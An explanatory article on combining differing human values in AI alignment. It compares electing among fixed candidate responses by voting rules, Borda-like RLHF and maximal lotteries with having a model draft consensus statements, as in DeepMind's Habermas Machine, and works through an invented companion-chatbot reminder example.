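# Electing one response or writing a consensus text: two ways to combine differing values in AI alignment

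## What it means to elect a response or to write a new one

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and values. Much of it concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People who use the same model often want different things from it, and when their values conflict, someone has to decide how to combine their views to determine the model's behavior. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, has dealt with such problems since the 1950s, mostly for groups that choose from an existing list of options. A language model can also write a new option that nobody had proposed.

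There are two basic designs. In a *selection design*, votes or ratings determine which existing candidate is adopted. A *candidate* is any complete text that could serve as the response, regardless of who or what wrote it. In a *synthesis design*, a model writes a new text from the participants' stated views. Both designs start from *value perspectives*, which are the views of particular people or groups about what makes a response good, based on what is important to them.

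### Why one response has to serve many people

Some of the disagreement would go away if every user had a different system, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, offers custom personalities. But a new user starts with the default. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), an account of a public survey on model behavior, describes defaults as powerful and concedes that on some questions no single default will satisfy everyone.

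Splitting people into groups with separate AI systems also has drawbacks. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) compares the situation to a group that cannot agree on a restaurant and divides into smaller parties. Dividing works for dinner but less well for a national government that wants one system for all its citizens. Several AI systems with competing goals may also come into conflict. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, records the worry that tailoring the model to each individual could narrow what that person reads and reinforce what they already think.

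A developer might instead let the model vary its answers so that, over many conversations, they match the spread of opinion in the population. But *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) points out that each user still sees one particular response.

### The voting rule inside pooled ratings

Developers commonly shape a language model's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. From many such comparisons the developer trains a reward model, a second program that gives any response a numerical score, and then adjusts the language model so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. The standard recipe, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each response x a score r(x) and assumes that the chance of a person preferring x to y depends only on the difference in scores:

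P(x preferred to y) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(y) − r(x)))

This is a sensible way to average out mistakes when people are all judging the same quality. But the formula doesn't account for people who want different things, so it treats real disagreement as noise around one true score.

In that case, the score ranks responses by *Borda count*, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, as Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning*. Here, a response's Borda count is the average share of people who prefer it to an alternative drawn at random. The scores produce this ranking because the model fits best when its predicted average win rate for every response equals the average win rate in the data, and a higher score always goes with a higher predicted win rate. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and no restriction on the scores, conditions that real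 training only approximates.

Siththaranjan and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Answers that mention the grant therefore lose most comparisons, and the assistant learns to mention it less often. Keeping the information would have inconvenienced the majority very little and helped the minority a great deal, but the comparisons don't record how much each choice mattered. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no deterministic method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, however many there are.

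Borda count may be a reasonable rule for some purposes, but a developer can apply it without having considered any other. Even a step that looks like data cleaning can change the rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before training, so a 51–49 split counts the same as a 95–5 split. The implied rule is then Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Later training can magnify the outcome, because strong optimization turns a small gap in score into a large gap in how often the model gives each response. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, argues that companies wanting a consistent, usable product tend to reward a single coherent pattern of responses, which smooths over legitimate differences unless someone commits to preserving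 them.

### Nine people and a companion chatbot

In an invented example, nine people must decide when a companion chatbot, one that plays a friend or partner, should remind its users that it is not human. They have three candidates: A, only when the user asks; B, at the start of every session; and C, once at sign-up. Each person rates each candidate from 1 (worst) to 7 (best).

| Number of people (invented) | A: only when asked | B: every session | C: once at sign-up |
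|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

State laws already differ on this question. New York requires a notice at the start of each session and at least every three hours after that, while California requires a clear notice but does not always require the operator to repeat it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws*. Of the three invented candidates, only B is close to New York's rule.

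Some researchers think rules of this sort are a mistake. An article in MSUToday (2026) reports no clear evidence that reminders stop people from forming attachments, since people who feel close to a chatbot generally already know it is not human. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say* describes the same researchers' opinion paper, which warns that reminders could worsen the distress of isolated users but allows that careful wording and timing may make them useful. Part of the dispute is therefore factual, and better evidence might change the minds of some of the nine. Evidence will help less with the rest, which concerns how to weigh candor against comfort.

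### Electing, writing, and doing both

Under a selection design, the nine vote on A, B and C, and one of the three becomes the chatbot's policy. A machine may write the candidates. Conitzer and colleagues sketch a system that generates many responses to a prompt, predicts how a representative set of people would rate each one, and returns the winner. This is still selection, because the system doesn't use any participant's stated views to write the responses.

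Under a synthesis design, each of the nine would explain in a few sentences what they want and why, and a model would draft a policy from their explanations. The draft might contain something absent from all three candidates, such as a notice at sign-up and another after several hours of unbroken use. A text meant to win endorsement from as much of the group as possible is called a *consensus statement*, even if some members disagree with it. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) see the main novelty in a language model's ability to propose new options that may attract more support, since classical social choice can only measure support for options on a fixed list. But they argue for keeping such models well away from formal democratic decisions.

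Systems often combine the two designs. A model can write sixteen drafts almost as easily as one, but the system then needs a way to choose among them. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) examines two prominent text-writing systems, the Habermas Machine (Google DeepMind's tool for drafting group statements) and Generative Social Choice (a method for producing a short set of statements). Both predict how much each participant would like the drafts and use those predictions to choose what to output. Systems that write candidates from people's views and then elect among them are *hybrids*.

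Most hybrids depend on a *personalized reward model*, which uses what a person has written to predict how much they would agree with a text. Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) built an early one in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*. Small groups in the UK wrote short opinions on questions such as whether to lower speed limits. The reward model took in the question, one person's opinion and one statement, and returned a score for how strongly that person was likely to agree. For training data, each participant rated six statements on a seven-point scale, which gave fifteen pairs to compare. The researchers dropped ties and raters whose repeated ratings did not match, then trained the model to predict which statement in each pair the participant had rated higher. The same model serves everyone, and its predictions are personal because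 it takes in each person's opinion.

When the system ran, a language model drafted sixteen statements from the group's opinions. Each draft had a predicted score for each participant, which makes 80 scores for a group of five. A *social welfare function*, a formula that combines the individual scores for a draft into one score for the group, then ranked the drafts, and the participants rated the top one. The formula can take the average or the lowest individual score.

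This amounts to a *simulated election*, in which a model predicts each participant's ballot. In the invented example, the model would read a paragraph by one of the four people who favor A and estimate how that person would rate a text they have never seen, a sign-up notice with a later reminder. Revel and Pénigaud cite a reported accuracy of 75 to 80 percent for Remesh, a discussion platform that predicts the votes its participants did not cast. Such predictions are useful, but at that rate one in every four or five is wrong, which could change the result of a close election.

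### The decisions every design makes

The designer first decides whose views count. Conitzer and colleagues would start with everyone the system will affect and then look for a smaller group that represents them. They observe that developers have mostly recruited through crowdwork platforms and contractors. LaCroix expects the most serious failures where the people who build, sell or use a system differ from the people who live with its effects. OpenAI surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries, all of whom had to be able to read English. In the invented example, nine devoted users of companion chatbots might well rate the candidates differently from nine parents or nine psychiatrists, and no voting rule can recover a view that none of the nine voters holds.

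Conitzer and colleagues want people's input to be natural to give, informative about their values, and usable in training, but these goals conflict. Voting for a first choice is quick, and in the invented example A would get four votes, B three and C two. Those votes would not show that five of the nine people like A least. Ratings do show this, and also that seven people give C exactly 4, but not whether those seven consider C a fair settlement or accept it grudgingly. Only free text is likely to show that, and a person or a model has to interpret free text before anyone can count it.

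The source of the candidate responses gets less attention than it should. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. If the model offers only secular replies, voting cannot show that many people wanted a religious one. The paper's survey of 15,000 people in five countries suggests that the problem is common. People differed widely in the responses they preferred, while 21 leading models, answering in English, stayed within a range of values that matched only 41 percent of those preferences. When the researchers sampled four responses at a time in the usual way, on average only 15 percent of the sets contained even one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60 percent. A system that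 writes a consensus text probably has the same weakness to some degree, since its drafts come from the same kind of model, though the participants' own words should reduce it.

The fourth decision is *how to combine the views*, which can settle the outcome by itself. Conitzer and colleagues construct a case in which 23 voters rank three options and three well-known voting rules elect three different winners. With selection, people can inspect the rule. In a pure synthesis design, the model combines the views as it writes, following an instruction in ordinary language, and nobody can tell how much weight each person received. Training on pooled ratings is similar in this respect. A hybrid uses an explicit rule for the final choice, but the available drafts still depend on the writing step.

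The last choice is *what to publish*. The output may be a single text, a short list of representative answers, or a random draw from several. The operator can also publish the level of support, so that readers can tell a response that five of nine people accepted from one that all nine accepted. Someone may also change or reject the result before it is adopted. In OpenAI's survey, participants ranked four responses to each prompt and gave their reasons. Researchers and models then used the rankings and reasons to propose changes to the company's written rules for model behavior. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest. It acknowledges that it did not take the final wording back to the participants.

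### What can go wrong

Four concerns apply to both designs. First, a text can win a vote or emerge from drafting mainly because it says too little for anyone to object to. Second, a minority's position can disappear, either because the minority loses every vote or because the drafting model leaves its point out. Third, the adopted response may contradict itself or what the same group adopted on a closely related question. Fourth, participants can manipulate the result by exaggerating their views, operators can do so by choosing convenient candidates or slanting the drafting instructions, and a model's own biases can tilt the drafts and the predicted ballots.

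## Electing a winner from a fixed set of candidates

In the invented companion-chatbot example, nine people rated three reminder policies: A, only when the user asks; B, at the start of every session; and C, once at sign-up. Their ratings imply that four people rank A > C > B, three rank B > C > A, and two rank C > B > A. A *voting rule* is a method for choosing a winner from such rankings. Any of the three policies can win with these same rankings, depending on the rule.

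### Four rules and three winners

*Plurality* counts only first places, so A wins with four.

*Instant runoff* also starts by counting first-place votes, but it then eliminates the candidate with the fewest and transfers each of those ballots to the voter's next choice. Here C is eliminated, its two votes go to B, and B beats A by 5 to 4.

Under *Borda count*, each ballot gives a candidate one point for every rival ranked below it. C gets one point from each of the seven people who rank it second and two from each of the two who rank it first, for a total of 11. A and B get 8 each.

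*Head-to-head majority* compares the candidates two at a time. C beats A by 5 to 4 and beats B by 6 to 3. A candidate that beats every other is called a *Condorcet winner*, after the eighteenth-century French mathematician who argued that such a candidate should be elected.

| Rule (invented ballots) | What it counts | A | B | C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First places | 4 | 3 | 2 | A |
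| Instant runoff | Votes in the last round | 4 | 5 | out | B |
| Borda | Points | 8 | 8 | 11 | C |
| Head-to-head majority | Contests won | 0 | 1 | 2 | C |

The plurality result is hard to defend because A would lose a head-to-head contest against either of the others. Instant runoff can eliminate a widely acceptable candidate early because too few voters rank it first. Here, six of the nine voters prefer C to B, but C is eliminated before the two are compared. Tideman (1987), in *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules*, treats this as a serious shortcoming. He also notes that under instant runoff, a candidate can lose because some voters ranked it higher.

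Borda and head-to-head majority agree here, but they can disagree. Borda measures how broadly acceptable a candidate is, which, according to Halpern and colleagues, favors compromises over polarizing options. The classic complaint is that it also favors bland responses over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate. Whether that is a fault depends on the use. For the default behavior of a product used by millions, a policy that seven people rate in the middle and two rate at the top seems a reasonable choice.

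### When majorities form a circle

Sometimes there is no Condorcet winner. In a different set of invented ballots from the same nine people, four rank A > B > C, three rank B > C > A, and two rank C > A > B. A beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4. Each person's ranking is consistent, but the majority preferences form a cycle, so whichever policy wins, a majority would have preferred another one.

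The *Schulze method* is a way of settling such cases. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, builds it on chains of victories. If A beats B and B beats C, then A has an indirect claim over C, and the claim is as strong as the weakest link in the chain. The method works in three steps:

1. For every pair of candidates, count how many voters prefer each to the other.
2. For every pair, find the strongest path in each direction, where the strength of a path is the strength of its weakest link.
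3. Rank x ahead of y if the strongest path from x to y is stronger than the strongest path back. The winner is a candidate with nobody ahead of it.

| Pair (invented ballots) | Strongest path | Strongest path back | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A→B: 6 | B→C→A: weaker of 7 and 5, so 5 | A |
| A and C | A→B→C: weaker of 6 and 7, so 6 | C→A: 5 | A |
| B and C | B→C: 7 | C→A→B: weaker of 5 and 6, so 5 | B |

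A wins, with B second. In a three-way circle like this one, electing anyone overrules some majority, and the method in effect overrules the smallest, the 5–4 vote for C over A. Electing B would have overruled the six people who prefer A to B, and electing C would have overruled the seven who prefer B to C.

The Schulze method elects the Condorcet winner when one exists, so C wins in the original example. By Schulze's count, more than 200 organizations use the method, including the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also uses it, but applies it to ballots that a model predicts.

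### Near-copies on the ballot

A language model asked for sixteen drafts is likely to write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Under some voting rules, such similar candidates can split the vote and lose. Tideman recalls running for class treasurer at twelve against Michelle. After a quick calculation, he nominated her best friend, Charlotte, and won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11.

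Tideman calls a set of candidates *clones* if no voter ranks a candidate outside the set between them or level with one of them. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if adding or removing a clone never changes whether some member of the set wins or whether any particular candidate outside it wins.

Suppose the drafting model adds A′, a reworded version of A, to the original invented ballots, and all nine people rank it just below A. Borda now gives A 17 points, C 16, B 13 and A′ 8, so A wins even though five of the nine people like it least of the original three. A gained a point on every ballot because everyone ranks it above A′, while C gained a point only from the five people who prefer it to A′. Under plurality, adding a near-copy can instead make the original lose, as in Tideman's school example. If two of A's four supporters prefer the new wording, A and A′ get two votes each and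 B wins with three.

Instant runoff still elects B, because votes for an eliminated clone pass to the remaining one. The Schulze method still elects C, because C still beats every rival head-to-head. Both rules are independent of clones, but participants may see this more easily for instant runoff than for the Schulze method. *Obvious Independence of Clones* (2022) uses a definition meant to capture how obvious this independence is, and proves that instant runoff meets it and the Schulze method does not.

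Berker, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Independence of Clones to Composition Consistency* that near-duplicates are much easier to produce when the candidates are drafts of a text than when they are politicians. The same is true when the candidates are AI systems because, as Conitzer and colleagues had already observed, a developer can enter a second version of a model with slightly different training.

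Clone independence has two limits that matter for generated text. First, it doesn't guarantee anything about which clone wins. Berker and colleagues give an example with fifteen voters in which eight prefer one clone to the other, but the Schulze method declares the two tied. Schulze reports that a version with a built-in tie-break avoids this problem. Another practical remedy is to hold a second vote among the versions of the winning answer. Second, real drafts are seldom exact clones. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) gives the example of a response that replaces an adjective with a synonym. If even one person ranks another response between the two wordings, the formal guarantee no longer applies, although a rule that handles exact clones well is still likely to work better than Borda or plurality.

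### Using the size of the ratings

A ranking doesn't record whether someone slightly prefers A or can't stand the alternatives. Ratings can, and social welfare functions make use of this. Bakker and colleagues used a standard family of these functions, in which one number, α, sets how much weight goes to the least satisfied people. For ratings u₁ to uₙ, the group score is

W(α) = [ (u₁^(1−α) + u₂^(1−α) + … + uₙ^(1−α)) / n ]^(1/(1−α)), for α ≥ 0 and α ≠ 1

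At α = 0, the score is the ordinary mean of the ratings. At α = 1, the formula would divide by zero, so the geometric mean replaces it, which is the nth root of the product of all n ratings. As α grows, low ratings count for more, and in the limit the score is the lowest rating anyone gave. That limit is *egalitarian welfare*, which Bakker and colleagues call Rawlsian after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued for judging arrangements by how the worst-off fare.

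| Group score (invented ratings) | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, α = 0 | 3.89 | 3.67 | 4.67 |
| Geometric mean, α = 1 | 2.77 | 2.60 | 4.53 |
| Minimum, α → ∞ | 1 | 1 | 4 |

C wins at every value of α, but a small change in the ratings shows how the choice of α can matter. Suppose the four people who favor A had rated C at 2 instead of 4. C's mean falls to 3.78, below A's 3.89, so the mean now elects A. The minimum still elects C, whose lowest rating is 2, compared with 1 for A. Nobody's ranking has changed, so Borda and the Schulze method would elect the same winners as before.

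This extra sensitivity is only useful if the ratings mean the same thing to different people. Bakker and colleagues say they assume this "for simplicity", but one person may use 7 for anything agreeable, while another saves it for perfection. Taking the mean assumes that a step from 3 to 4 is worth the same to everyone, while taking the minimum assumes that one person's 2 is worse than another person's 3. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), including Bakker, call it a "questionable assumption" that one person's strength of preference can be weighed directly against another's, and add that it may reward participants who exaggerate. The Habermas Machine, the successor to Bakker and colleagues' system, converts predicted scores into rankings before it counts them.

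Predicted ratings call for further caution. Bakker and colleagues' personalized reward model was trained only to predict which of two statements the same person had rated higher. Adding ten points to all of one participant's scores would leave those predictions unchanged, so the training data do little to determine whether one person's predicted score is higher or lower than another's. Such a shift does not affect which draft has the highest mean, since it raises every draft's mean equally. It can change which draft has the highest minimum, because the minimum depends on comparing levels between people.

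That may be part of why the choice of function made so little difference in practice. In a separate experiment comparing the functions, Bakker and colleagues found no reliable difference in either the average or the lowest agreement rating. Sixteen drafts written for the same few people may also rarely differ enough for the mean and the minimum to produce different winners. In either case, a designer shouldn't expect to protect a minority just by changing α.

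### What Arrow's theorem rules out

It would be convenient to find a voting rule with none of these faults. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, for rankings, there isn't one. His theorem applies to any finite group of at least two voters and three or more candidates. It concerns rules that turn the voters' rankings into a ranking for the group, and it asks for four things:

- **Any ballots.** The rule gives a complete group ranking, without circles, whatever the voters' rankings are.
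- **Unanimity.** If everyone ranks x above y, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y, and not on where they put anything else.
- **No dictator.** There is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all four conditions. In practice, rules give up the independence condition, as happened in the invented elections. Under Borda, adding a copy of A moved A above C, although nobody had changed their view of A and C. The Schulze method also breaks the condition, since it ranked A above C in the circle, but if B withdraws, C beats A by 5 to 4.

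So an operator can't claim to have found the one correct rule for combining rankings, or promise that losing candidates never affect who wins. But this doesn't mean that most elections go wrong. In the original example, C beats every other candidate and still wins if A or B is removed. The theorem also doesn't apply to rules that use comparable ratings. Adding or removing B doesn't change the mean ratings of A and C, as long as people don't adjust their ratings based on the other candidates. Someone who needs a single response doesn't need a full group ranking, though there are related impossibility results for rules that only pick winners.

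Arrow's theorem gives little support for having a model write a compromise instead of holding a vote, though it is sometimes taken as a reason to do so. If a system writes several drafts and chooses among them by predicted rankings, Arrow's conditions apply to that choice as they would to any other election. If it writes only one draft, nobody knows which of the conditions the drafting step meets.

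Unanimity is the least controversial of the four. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) treat a version of it as the part of preference aggregation that remains possible despite the impossibility results. Under their version, an AI system should not choose an option when everyone concerned prefers another that is available and permitted. Ordinary preference training doesn't guarantee even this.

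### Preference training as an election

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that, under ideal conditions, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) ranks responses by Borda count. Suppose a developer collects unlimited comparisons from the nine people in the original invented ballots, with each pair of policies equally common. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores are equal for A and B and about 0.45 higher for C, the same order as their Borda points of 8, 8 and 11. The fitted model predicts an even split between A and B, although five of the nine people prefer B.

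The next stage of training widens C's lead. In the standard formula given by Halpern and colleagues, this stage multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(k × score), where k sets how strongly training favors higher scores. If the model starts out choosing the three policies equally often, C's share rises from 33 percent to 44 percent at k = 1 and to 98 percent at k = 10.

The training also shares Borda's problem with near-copies. If the reworded A were among the responses people compared, the reward model would score A above C. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proposes weighting each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closer to it than to any other, so that ten paraphrases together count for about as much as one distinctive answer. The designer no longer has to detect duplicates but, as Halpern and colleagues point out, has to specify when two responses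 count as close.

Ge and colleagues (2024) found a more basic problem, which Halpern and colleagues describe in their survey. With no restriction on the scores, this kind of training respects unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the preferred response scores higher. But real reward models compute every score from the same parameters so that they can judge responses nobody has rated. Ge and colleagues proved that, for simple models whose score is a weighted sum of a response's features, training can produce a model that scores one response above another that every annotator prefers. Hollender and Kraiczy later extended this result to more flexible models.

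A reward model can contradict a preference that everyone shares. Suppose a model scores a reminder only by multiplying its length by a fixed number. All nine people prefer a one-line reminder to none, and prefer either to a ten-page one. If the number is positive, the ten-page reminder scores highest. If it is negative, no reminder scores higher than one line. Training settles on a negative number because the comparisons with the ten-page reminder involve much bigger differences in length, so the model wrongly ranks no reminder above one line. Actual reward models use far more than length, and the proofs don't show how often they fail in this way. But agreement among the annotators doesn't guarantee that the model learned their shared preference, so it makes sense to test a trained reward model on the comparisons where they all agreed.

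#### How much the comparisons can cost

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines *distortion* as the average benefit users could have had from the best policy, divided by the average benefit they get from the trained one, in the worst case. A distortion of 2 means that users may receive only half of the average benefit that was possible.

In their model, each person values every response somewhere between 0 and 1 and chooses between two responses with some randomness. A parameter β sets how closely choices follow values. A person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 73 percent of the time when β = 1, and more than 99 percent of the time when β = 5. If each person supplies a single comparison, no training method can guarantee a distortion below

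(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5. More reliable choices make the result worse because someone who mildly prefers A and someone who badly needs A will both pick A nearly every time, so their choices no longer show how strongly each prefers it.

RLHF does worse than this minimum. Gölz and colleagues found that its distortion grows at least in proportion to β and at most in proportion to β² when there is no limit on how far training can move the model. Developers usually impose a limit to keep the model close to where it started, and the researchers found cases where the distortion grows exponentially under such a limit.

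*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a later paper by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Haghtalab, traces the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses that people compared and the responses that the model gave before training. When the two match, a version of RLHF that caps the rewards comes within a constant factor of the best guarantee any method can offer. This gives developers a reason to collect comparisons of their own model's outputs instead of reusing comparisons of another model's.

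Asking each person for more than one comparison may be simpler still. With one comparison per person, a group that is indifferent between two responses produces the same data as a group split evenly between two strong preferences, because each response wins half the time. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild assumptions, two comparisons per person are enough to recover the mix of preferences in the population, and therefore any social welfare function the developer cares about.

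#### Electing a mixture

*Nash learning from human feedback* is the method that reaches the lower bound on distortion. It trains the model toward a mixture of responses that no other mixture would beat, on average, in head-to-head comparisons, and it does not use a single score for each response. Social choice theorists call this target a *maximal lottery*, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) proposes it as a replacement for RLHF.

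If there is a Condorcet winner, the lottery always picks it, so it picks C in the original invented example. When majorities form a circle, the lottery mixes more than one candidate, as *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows for Nash learning. For the circular ballots above, it picks A five times in nine, C three times and B once. No single policy wins more often than it loses against that mixture.

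This is a principled way to handle a circle, and for many conversational questions a varied answer does no harm. It suits the reminder policy less well, because few operators would want chance to decide whether a user learns that their companion is a machine, and in a state that requires a notice they could not allow it. Halpern and colleagues note that although exact duplicates leave a maximal lottery unchanged, near-copies can still shift it, however close they are.

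A single lottery for the whole population can also serve some groups badly. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, let the mixture depend on which groups a user belongs to, and extend the best possible guarantee to every group at once, even when groups overlap. They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per respondent and measuring the benefit with ratings they had held back. The distortion for the worst-served group averaged 1.08, against 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The method requires that the groups be named in advance and that the system know who belongs to them. It looks better than choosing one winner for everyone when those conditions hold and different users may receive different answers. It doesn't help when the group needs a single policy or a single text.

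### The candidate pool sets the limit

All of these methods choose only from the candidates on the list, so leaving one off can decide the result. If the operator in the original invented example offers only A and B, B wins the majority vote by 5 to 4, even though C would beat B by 6 to 3. If the operator uses the mean rating instead, A wins by 3.89 to 3.67. An operator who wants to exclude C can therefore elect either A or B by leaving C off the list and choosing the rule.

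A better voting rule doesn't remove this power over the agenda. Dutta and colleagues, whose work Berker and colleagues summarize, proved that under every rule that respects unanimity and has no dictator, there are elections in which some candidate does better by not running. Clone independence prevents an operator from swinging the vote with paraphrases, but it doesn't help when a position is missing altogether. If the candidates are sixteen wordings of A, voters still have only one policy to choose from.

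When a model writes the candidates, the slate may leave out some views without anyone intending it. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that voters could feel unrepresented by the slate even if their votes are counted fairly. The Habermas Machine had no special mechanism for making its drafts diverse, except a check that no two were identical. The researchers suggest that the drafts should, on average, reflect the spread of opinion in the group, while individual drafts lean toward different sides.

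An operator can widen the pool by letting participants nominate candidates. The prompt can also ask for responses that express different values, which worked well in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Publishing the full list along with the result lets outsiders see what was missing. Each added candidate gives people more to read before they rank. A computer can work through the 120 head-to-head contests among sixteen drafts almost instantly, but few volunteers will read sixteen drafts carefully, which is one reason designers turn to predicted ballots.

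Even a long list contains only the candidates that people or models proposed. In the invented example, the seven people who gave C a 4 might prefer a sign-up notice with a later reminder, but they couldn't say so on their ballots because that policy wasn't on the list.

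## Writing a compromise by drafting, scoring and revising

The Habermas Machine starts from paragraphs that people write in their own words, so it can produce a policy that nobody had listed. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people who deliberate rationally under ideal conditions will reach agreement. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, modeled it on caucusing, in which a human mediator meets each person privately and then proposes a text to all of them. The participants never talk to one another.

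### One question from start to finish

A group of about five people spends roughly fifteen minutes on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

1. Each person has five minutes to write a private opinion of 10 to 200 words. The average is 65 words, and most people give both a position and a reason for it.
2. A language model reads the question and all the opinions, and writes sixteen candidate statements.
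3. A personalized reward model scores the sixteen drafts for each person, using that person's opinion, and the system turns the scores into a predicted ranking.
4. The Schulze method combines the predicted rankings, with equal weight for everyone, and picks one draft.
5. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several statements. The participants rank these themselves, and the Schulze method picks a winner from their real rankings.
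6. Each person privately writes a critique of the winner.
7. The language model receives the opinions, the first winner and the critiques, and the system drafts and selects revised statements in the same way as before. The participants rank those too.
8. Each person chooses between the first winner and the revised winner.

Steps 6 and 7 make up a *critique round*, in which participants comment on a draft and the model revises it.

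A model predicts the ballots in step 4, while people cast their own in steps 5 and 7. In the sessions described in *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, participants normally ranked four statements. If each statement was chosen from its own set of sixteen drafts, the four came from sixty-four drafts in total.

### What the two models learned from

Both models began as versions of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model from 2022. The drafting model has 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the reward model has 1.4 billion.

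The researchers trained the drafting model on the best of its own output. Early versions wrote statements for real groups, whose members rated them for quality. According to *habermas machine*, statements with an average rating above 5 out of 7 became training examples, together with the opinions and critiques they were based on. The data covered 578 groups, 2,473 people and 1,630 questions, and there were three rounds of training with about 5,000 examples each.

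Bakker and colleagues, who built the 2022 predecessor, also selected training examples by quality rather than by how much people agreed with them, so that the drafts would keep taking different stances and there would be a choice at the scoring step. They decided against having expert writers supply example answers, because earlier research on summarization had found that a model trained this way can learn to imitate its examples, including the poor ones, at the expense of the real goal.

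The reward model learned from participants' rankings and quality ratings. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted the Bradley–Terry formula to them.

Tessler and colleagues (2026) argue that a fair system needs a reward model that is equally accurate for everyone. Language models may, for example, be worse at predicting the preferences of people who write in non-standard English. The election would then count all ballots equally, but the ballots predicted for these people would be wrong more often. Tessler and colleagues suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, and asking them for more detail when the model's prediction is uncertain.

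The 2022 system differed mainly in how it chose among its drafts and what participants could do afterwards.

| | 2022 system | Habermas Machine (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts per selection | 16 | 16 |
| Reward model trained on | Ratings, split into pairs | Rankings, split into pairs |
| Predicted scores combined by | Social welfare function, usually the mean | Schulze method |
| What participants do with the statements | Rate them | Rank them, criticize the winner, rank the revisions |
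| Critique rounds | None | One |

### What one statement kept, dropped and added

Bakker and colleagues print a randomly chosen example of a statement based on three opinions about the divisive question of whether to lower the speed limit on roads.

The first person was content with the higher limits, but wanted to reduce and better enforce some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, to prevent accidents. The second wanted lower limits, arguing that fast driving pollutes more and hardly shortens journeys, and that slower traffic would save fuel, release fewer tire particles and cause fewer deaths. The third thought the limits were mostly fine and approved of the reduced ones around local schools and parks.

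The system wrote a statement in the group's name, in which it said that current speed limits are appropriate and need stricter enforcement, particularly where there are many pedestrians, such as near schools. It added that people need more education about the effects of driving too fast, including on fuel efficiency and pollution.

The statement keeps the third person's general satisfaction and the first person's call for enforcement. It drops every proposal to lower a limit, although two of the three people wanted at least some limits lowered. It also leaves out road deaths and tire particles. The second person's points about fuel and pollution appear only as topics for an education campaign, which none of the three had asked for.

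This draft won because it had the highest predicted average agreement of the sixteen. The selection step doesn't check whether a statement follows from the opinions, and the 2022 system gave participants no chance to have the statement revised. With a critique round, the second person could have objected that the text uses their reasons but leaves out their conclusion.

The Habermas Machine adds ideas too. *habermas machine* describes a session on compulsory voting in which the winning statement mainly opposed compulsion and proposed that the government invest in other ways of raising turnout, an idea no participant had suggested. The group needs to vote on such additions because the participants' opinions don't show that anyone wants them.

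### A fourth reminder policy

In the invented companion-chatbot example, suppose the nine people explain their views. The four who favor A find repeated notices patronizing. The three who favor B worry about users who lose track of what they are talking to. The two who favor C want everyone told once, clearly. The first winning draft has a notice at sign-up and another after several hours of continuous use. In their critiques, some of the four object to timed interruptions, and some of the three point out that a user can be confused in the first ten minutes. The model then writes candidate D, which reminds users at sign-up and again when they seem mistaken or distressed.

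| Number of people (invented) | A: only when asked | B: every session | C: once at sign-up | D: sign-up, then as needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 6 |
| Mean rating | 3.89 | 3.67 | 4.67 | 5.67 |
| Lowest rating | 1 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

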